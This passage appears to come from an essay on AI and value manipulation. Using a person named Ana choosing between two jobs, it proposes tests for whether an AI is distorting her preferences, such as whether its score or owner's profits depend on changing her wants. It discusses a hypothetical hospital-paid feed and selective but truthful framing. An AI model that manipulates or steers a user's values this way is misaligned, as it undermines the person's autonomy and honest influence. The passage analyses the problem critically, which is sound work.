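Another test, based on Sharadin's objection, is whether the AI's score or its owner's profits depend on changing what the person wants. A hospital that paid for Ana's feed would fail it. Because the test concerns the system rather than Ana, a regulator could apply it to a company's contracts and training methods, but it would not catch an AI that distorted her values by accident.

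Together, these tests rule out the feed and permit an honest comparison of the two jobs. They help less when what the AI says is true and well meant but selective. The AI can't tell Ana everything at once, and whether it starts with the patients or with the freedom to write could affect which job she comes to prefer. If she already had a ranking, we could in principle check whether the conversation had changed it. On Monday she has none, so we have nothing to compare the result with. The AI could at least repeat the conversation in the opposite order and tell her if her answer changes.
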